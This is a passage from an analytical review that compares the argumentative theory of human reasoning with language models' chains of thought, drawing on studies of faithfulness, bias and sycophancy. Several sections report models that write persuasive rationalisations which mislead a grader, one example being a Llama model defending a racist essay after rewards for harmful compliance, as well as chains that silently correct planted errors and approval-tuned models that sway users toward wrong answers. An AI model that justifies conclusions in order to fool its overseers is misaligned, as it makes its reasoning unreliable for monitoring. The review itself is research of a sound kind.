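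The 2017 version of the theory gives justification its own function because people who give bad reasons can lose their reputation and their partners. A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so a listener's low opinion of its reasons affects what it writes for the next user only if the developer later trains on the exchange. Pecher counts a mixture of shared and competing interests among the conditions for human reasoning to emerge. His models had nothing comparable, since his prompts told them to find fault. They did show traces of another condition, the ability to keep track of what others believe. For example, some critics dismissed another model as "inconsistent" because of its earlier answers.

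The largest difference is that a chain of thought can change the model's own answer, whereas Mercier and Sperber think that a person's reasons seldom produce her own conclusion and mostly affect her listeners. A written step can have this effect because each new token depends on the text so far. Boppana and colleagues tested how much of the text their models needed by stopping a chain once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on recall questions but only 30% on graduate-level science, with similar accuracy. When a model is trained on an outcome reward, its chain of thought can raise the reward only through the model's own answer. A human argument instead benefits the speaker through its effect on somebody else.

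### The predictions side by side

Four of the theory's predictions about people have counterparts in experiments on checking, debate or motivated reasoning in models. The fifth, that people choose whatever is easiest to defend, has a rough counterpart in an older experiment. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for the attraction effect by measuring the change in how often they chose a product after the researchers added a clearly worse one. A score of 0 means no effect. The experiment compared three families of model before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Each of the four tuned models received two scores, one for when the better product was the cheaper of the two and one for when it was the more expensive. Three of the eight scores were positive (0.08 to 0.24) and five were negative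 (−0.18 to −0.02).

| Prediction | People | Language models | Could the cause be the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided search | They look mainly for reasons on their own side | After rewards for one kind of answer, chains bend opposing instructions to fit it | In part: both involve a conclusion that comes before the reasons, but the models had nobody to persuade |
| Leniency to oneself | More than half rejected their own argument when they thought a stranger had made it | They rate their own work higher in their own turn, but naming a different author changes little | Probably not: people respond to whose argument they think it is |
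| Gains from dialogue | One person with a provable answer can often convince a group | Copies of one model gain little or nothing, and different models sometimes gain | Only in that people or models with different knowledge can correct one another |
| Hardening in solitude | Opinions become slightly more extreme after silent thought | A model that could see its first answer never changed it unless advice opposed it | Unclear: the model test measured persistence, not extremity, and psychologists dispute the human cause |
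| Choosing what is defensible | The attraction effect grows when people expect to justify their choice | The attraction effect appears in some models after tuning and not in others | Possibly, if a grader reads the reasons, but the test involved no audience |

The second row matters most because the contrast between producing and evaluating arguments distinguishes the theory from its rivals. If models were lenient toward their own arguments for the reason the theory gives, a false label about who wrote an argument should affect them as it affects people. But the position of the text and the fact that the model has just written it seem to matter more than the label.

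For the last row, researchers could repeat Simonson's experiment on models, telling some of them that a reader will judge the reasons for their choice. Without that comparison, an attraction effect in a model could equally result from imitating human shoppers.

### Readers who approve and instructions that conflict

Evolved justification and trained chains of thought are most alike when a grader reads the model's reasons. Training then favours whatever text makes the grader approve, much as natural selection is supposed to have favoured whatever convinced a listener. Researchers have trained models on people's approval, and those models became better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

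A grader is not much like an opponent in conversation, because it normally scores one finished response. Mercier and Sperber argue that people open with weak arguments because they can improve them after an objection. Scoring a single response should instead favour the most impressive case the model can produce at once. This fits Dessalles's theory, in which people argue to display their abilities, better than Mercier and Sperber's.

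Chains of thought also resemble human rationalization when instructions conflict with trained habits. Besides studying choices about risk and delay, Howe and Carroll rewarded Llama for complying with a set of 300 harmful requests, then told it to follow safety principles. In one chain, the model generated an argument that a racist essay would do good by angering people and so leading to change.

Howe and Carroll tested whether such reasoning convinces a reader. They gave the principles and the final answer to the same Llama model without the extra training, and asked whether the answer respected the principles, first without the chain of thought and then with it. The number of answers that this reader approved only with the chain rose during training in all five settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable reader, was misled in at most two cases out of 60.

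Training had rewarded Llama for its conclusion, not for convincing this reader. The instructions made that conclusion awkward to defend, and the text Llama wrote to reconcile the two happened to be persuasive. This fits Mercier and Sperber's claim that reasons usually follow the conclusion. It does not support their claim that reasoning evolved for argument, because the persuasion here was a side effect of training on the answer.

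### Hard problems with checkable answers

The comparison between evolved justification and trained chains of thought is weakest where a program can check the answer and the model cannot reach it without writing out intermediate steps. A wrong answer gets no reward there, however well the chain defends it, so training favours chains that find the right answer. The validity of a formal proof, for example, does not depend on whether anyone finds it convincing.

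One large test seems to contradict this. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 7,186 problems from seven fields. Each model first answered normally. Then the researchers inserted a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of its chain of thought and let it continue. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

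- its reasoning and answer agreed in the normal run;
- they also agreed after the insertion, or the model explained its change of position by pointing to a specific flaw;
- the insertion changed the position of its reasoning or its answer.

The models met all three conditions about half the time. They did so on 70% of legal questions, but only 28% of mathematics problems and 24% of programming problems, the fields where answers are easiest to check.

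Han and colleagues attribute the low scores to silent corrections. In mathematics, a model that continues from a false step has to correct it to finish the problem, and it often doesn't mention the correction. In law, several positions are defensible, so the model can continue consistently from the planted one. A silent correction makes the chain a poor record of how the model reached its answer, but it is not motivated reasoning, because the model abandons the planted conclusion instead of defending it.

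The definition is also strict. A model that openly identifies the planted mistake and returns to its first answer fails the third condition because it has changed neither its position nor its answer. The mathematics came from school problems and a general-knowledge exam, so the scores are weak evidence about problems that are hard for these models. Accuracy was no guide to faithfulness in these tests. Once Han and colleagues allowed for differences between models and fields, the correlation was only 0.09, which could easily be chance.

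*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites a finding that is ambiguous in the same way. After training for reasoning, models follow a corrupted step less than before. Either their answers depend less on the chain, or the models have become better at noticing mistakes.

### Reasons learned from human writing

Models might also write justifications because people do. In pretraining, before any training on rewards, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of mostly human text. Chuma and his co-authors point out that people write down arguments and explanations but leave almost no record of how they recognize a face or sense that a proof is wrong. If human reasons are mostly made for other people, a model that imitates them will produce the same kind of text even when it has no one to persuade. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy start from the same premise and suppose that models can judge arguments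 quickly because they learned from human conversation.

The 2023 experiment by Itzhak and colleagues seems to count against inheritance. They also measured belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. The pretrained models scored between −0.03 and 0.05, where 0 is no bias, and the tuned versions scored between 0.19 and 0.65. However, the researchers tested the pretrained models by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, while the tuned models wrote their own. A pretrained model that barely understands the task would also show no bias. These models are now several generations old.

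Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) later separated the effects of pretraining and instruction data in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, three times each with different random seeds, and scored every resulting model on 32 cognitive biases. Models trained on the same instruction data should have similar scores if that data caused the biases, while models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar scores if pretraining did.

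Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. The researchers scored how well the models grouped on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a model is no closer to its own group than to the other. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern. But 0.104 is a weak grouping, and OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in the text they learned from. The models also learned from examples in the instruction data, so the experiment does not test the effect of rewards.

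Inheritance and reward can work together, as the toy example with computing and defending chains suggests. In that example, the push from the reward was proportional to q(1 − q), where *q* is the share of computing chains. This factor is 0.25 when the model writes both kinds equally often, about 0.01 when one kind makes up 1% of its chains, and zero when it never writes one of them. A reward can therefore act only on chains that the model already sometimes produces. The model learns most of these kinds of chains from human text, and the reward changes how often it writes each kind.

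Howe and Carroll's results fit this division. They trained copies of the same Llama model with rewards for opposite preferences, and the copies gave opposite arguments. What the copies inherited from the original model cannot explain why one defended risk and the other safety, but it may well explain why both could produce a passable defence.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Because developers often publish several versions of a model, researchers can compare its chains before and after a stage of training. Han and colleagues did this with two model families. In the table, the first figure is the share of problems on which the version was faithful. The figure in brackets is the share of problems that were scored, which were those where the planted argument contradicted the model's own reasoning.

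| Training after pretraining | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% (69%) | 66% (42%) |
| Imitation of worked examples | 60% (74%) | 61% (70%) |
| Rewards | 59% (54%) | not tested |
| Imitation, then rewards | 46% (72%) | 51% (73%) |

Adding rewards after imitation lowered faithfulness by 14 points in one family and 10 in the other. Rewards alone made no difference in MiMo, though fewer problems counted toward that result. So the effect of rewards seems to depend on what the model did beforehand, as the toy example suggests.

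Research on chess has had similar results. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that rewards made reasoning unfaithful in a model that had first learned from examples of best moves, so that it often gave a move unconnected with its reasoning. Models that had first learned from whole sequences of moves largely stayed faithful. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the training data also largely determine whether rewards make chains easier to monitor. When chains did become easier to monitor, it was not because models relied on them more.

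Comparing a model before and after a training stage can show that a property appeared during that stage, but not which feature of the stage was responsible, because training changes the model's accuracy and style together. To identify the cause, researchers would need a second copy that goes through the same stage with a different reward, as Howe and Carroll had. Their Llama had already been through instruction tuning, so its habit of justifying itself could have come from that tuning or from pretraining.

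If models and people changed their behaviour in the same way, that would not prove that the changes had the same cause, but comparing them does show how fixed a habit is. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes a method that uses a probe during training to discourage text written after the model has settled on an answer. In the paper's main example, the extra text disappears and the answer stays the same. If such results hold up generally, developers can remove this kind of padding by changing the training.

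### Talking to a chatbot

Chuma and his co-authors apply the theory to conversations between users and chatbots. In a human argument, each side scrutinizes the other's case, so the reasons that survive have been tested by someone who wanted to refute them. A model tuned on approval tends to take the user's side. Talking to it therefore looks like a dialogue but has, in their words, "the inner structure of the solitude in which [reasoning] fails". The user brings a view and the chatbot supplies fluent reasons for it, but nobody evaluates them.

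The paper presents this as an interpretive conjecture. It cites research showing that models' answers drift towards what the user believes, but its own evidence from conversations is a footnote about three AI assistants that agreed with Chuma or repeated his ideas. Two of the paper's authors work for Shuhari System, which sells a version of the memory hardware that the paper recommends for keeping a checkable record of a model's reasoning.

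The argument is plausible for a user who wants support, but thinking alone may be the wrong comparison. Someone thinking alone has only the arguments she can come up with, whereas a chatbot can supply dozens she has never heard. The user is more like a member of a like-minded group, who hears new reasons for what she already thinks. Persuasive arguments theory would then predict a larger shift in opinion than thinking alone produces. An experiment could compare people who think about an opinion alone, discuss it with a chatbot that agrees, or discuss it with one that argues back.

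The conjecture also applies less well to questions with a provable answer. A chatbot that explains why the ball costs 5 cents in the bat-and-ball problem gives the user the opposing argument they lacked, and people accept such arguments when they read them in print. Chuma and his co-authors add that the setting affects how critically people read a model's reasoning. Someone who consults it privately to support an answer she favours will read it less critically than a seminar group that treats it as somebody else's work. This prediction follows from the experiments on selective laziness and would be easy to test.

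Others use the theory to design better conversations. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) proposes that assistants should confront users with diverse viewpoints. But an assistant that disagrees on instruction resembles an appointed devil's advocate, and in Nemeth's experiments such advocates helped less than people who really disagreed. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) raises the worry that personalized information leaves people with less common ground. If so, they will argue less productively, because a speaker has to start from premises her listener already accepts.

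*Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) proposes that models help people work out their own positions before a group meets, but leave the evaluating to people, because confirmation bias does little harm when others are ready to challenge it. The plan depends on members bringing different arguments. If they all prepare with the same model, they may bring the same arguments and be less able to correct one another.
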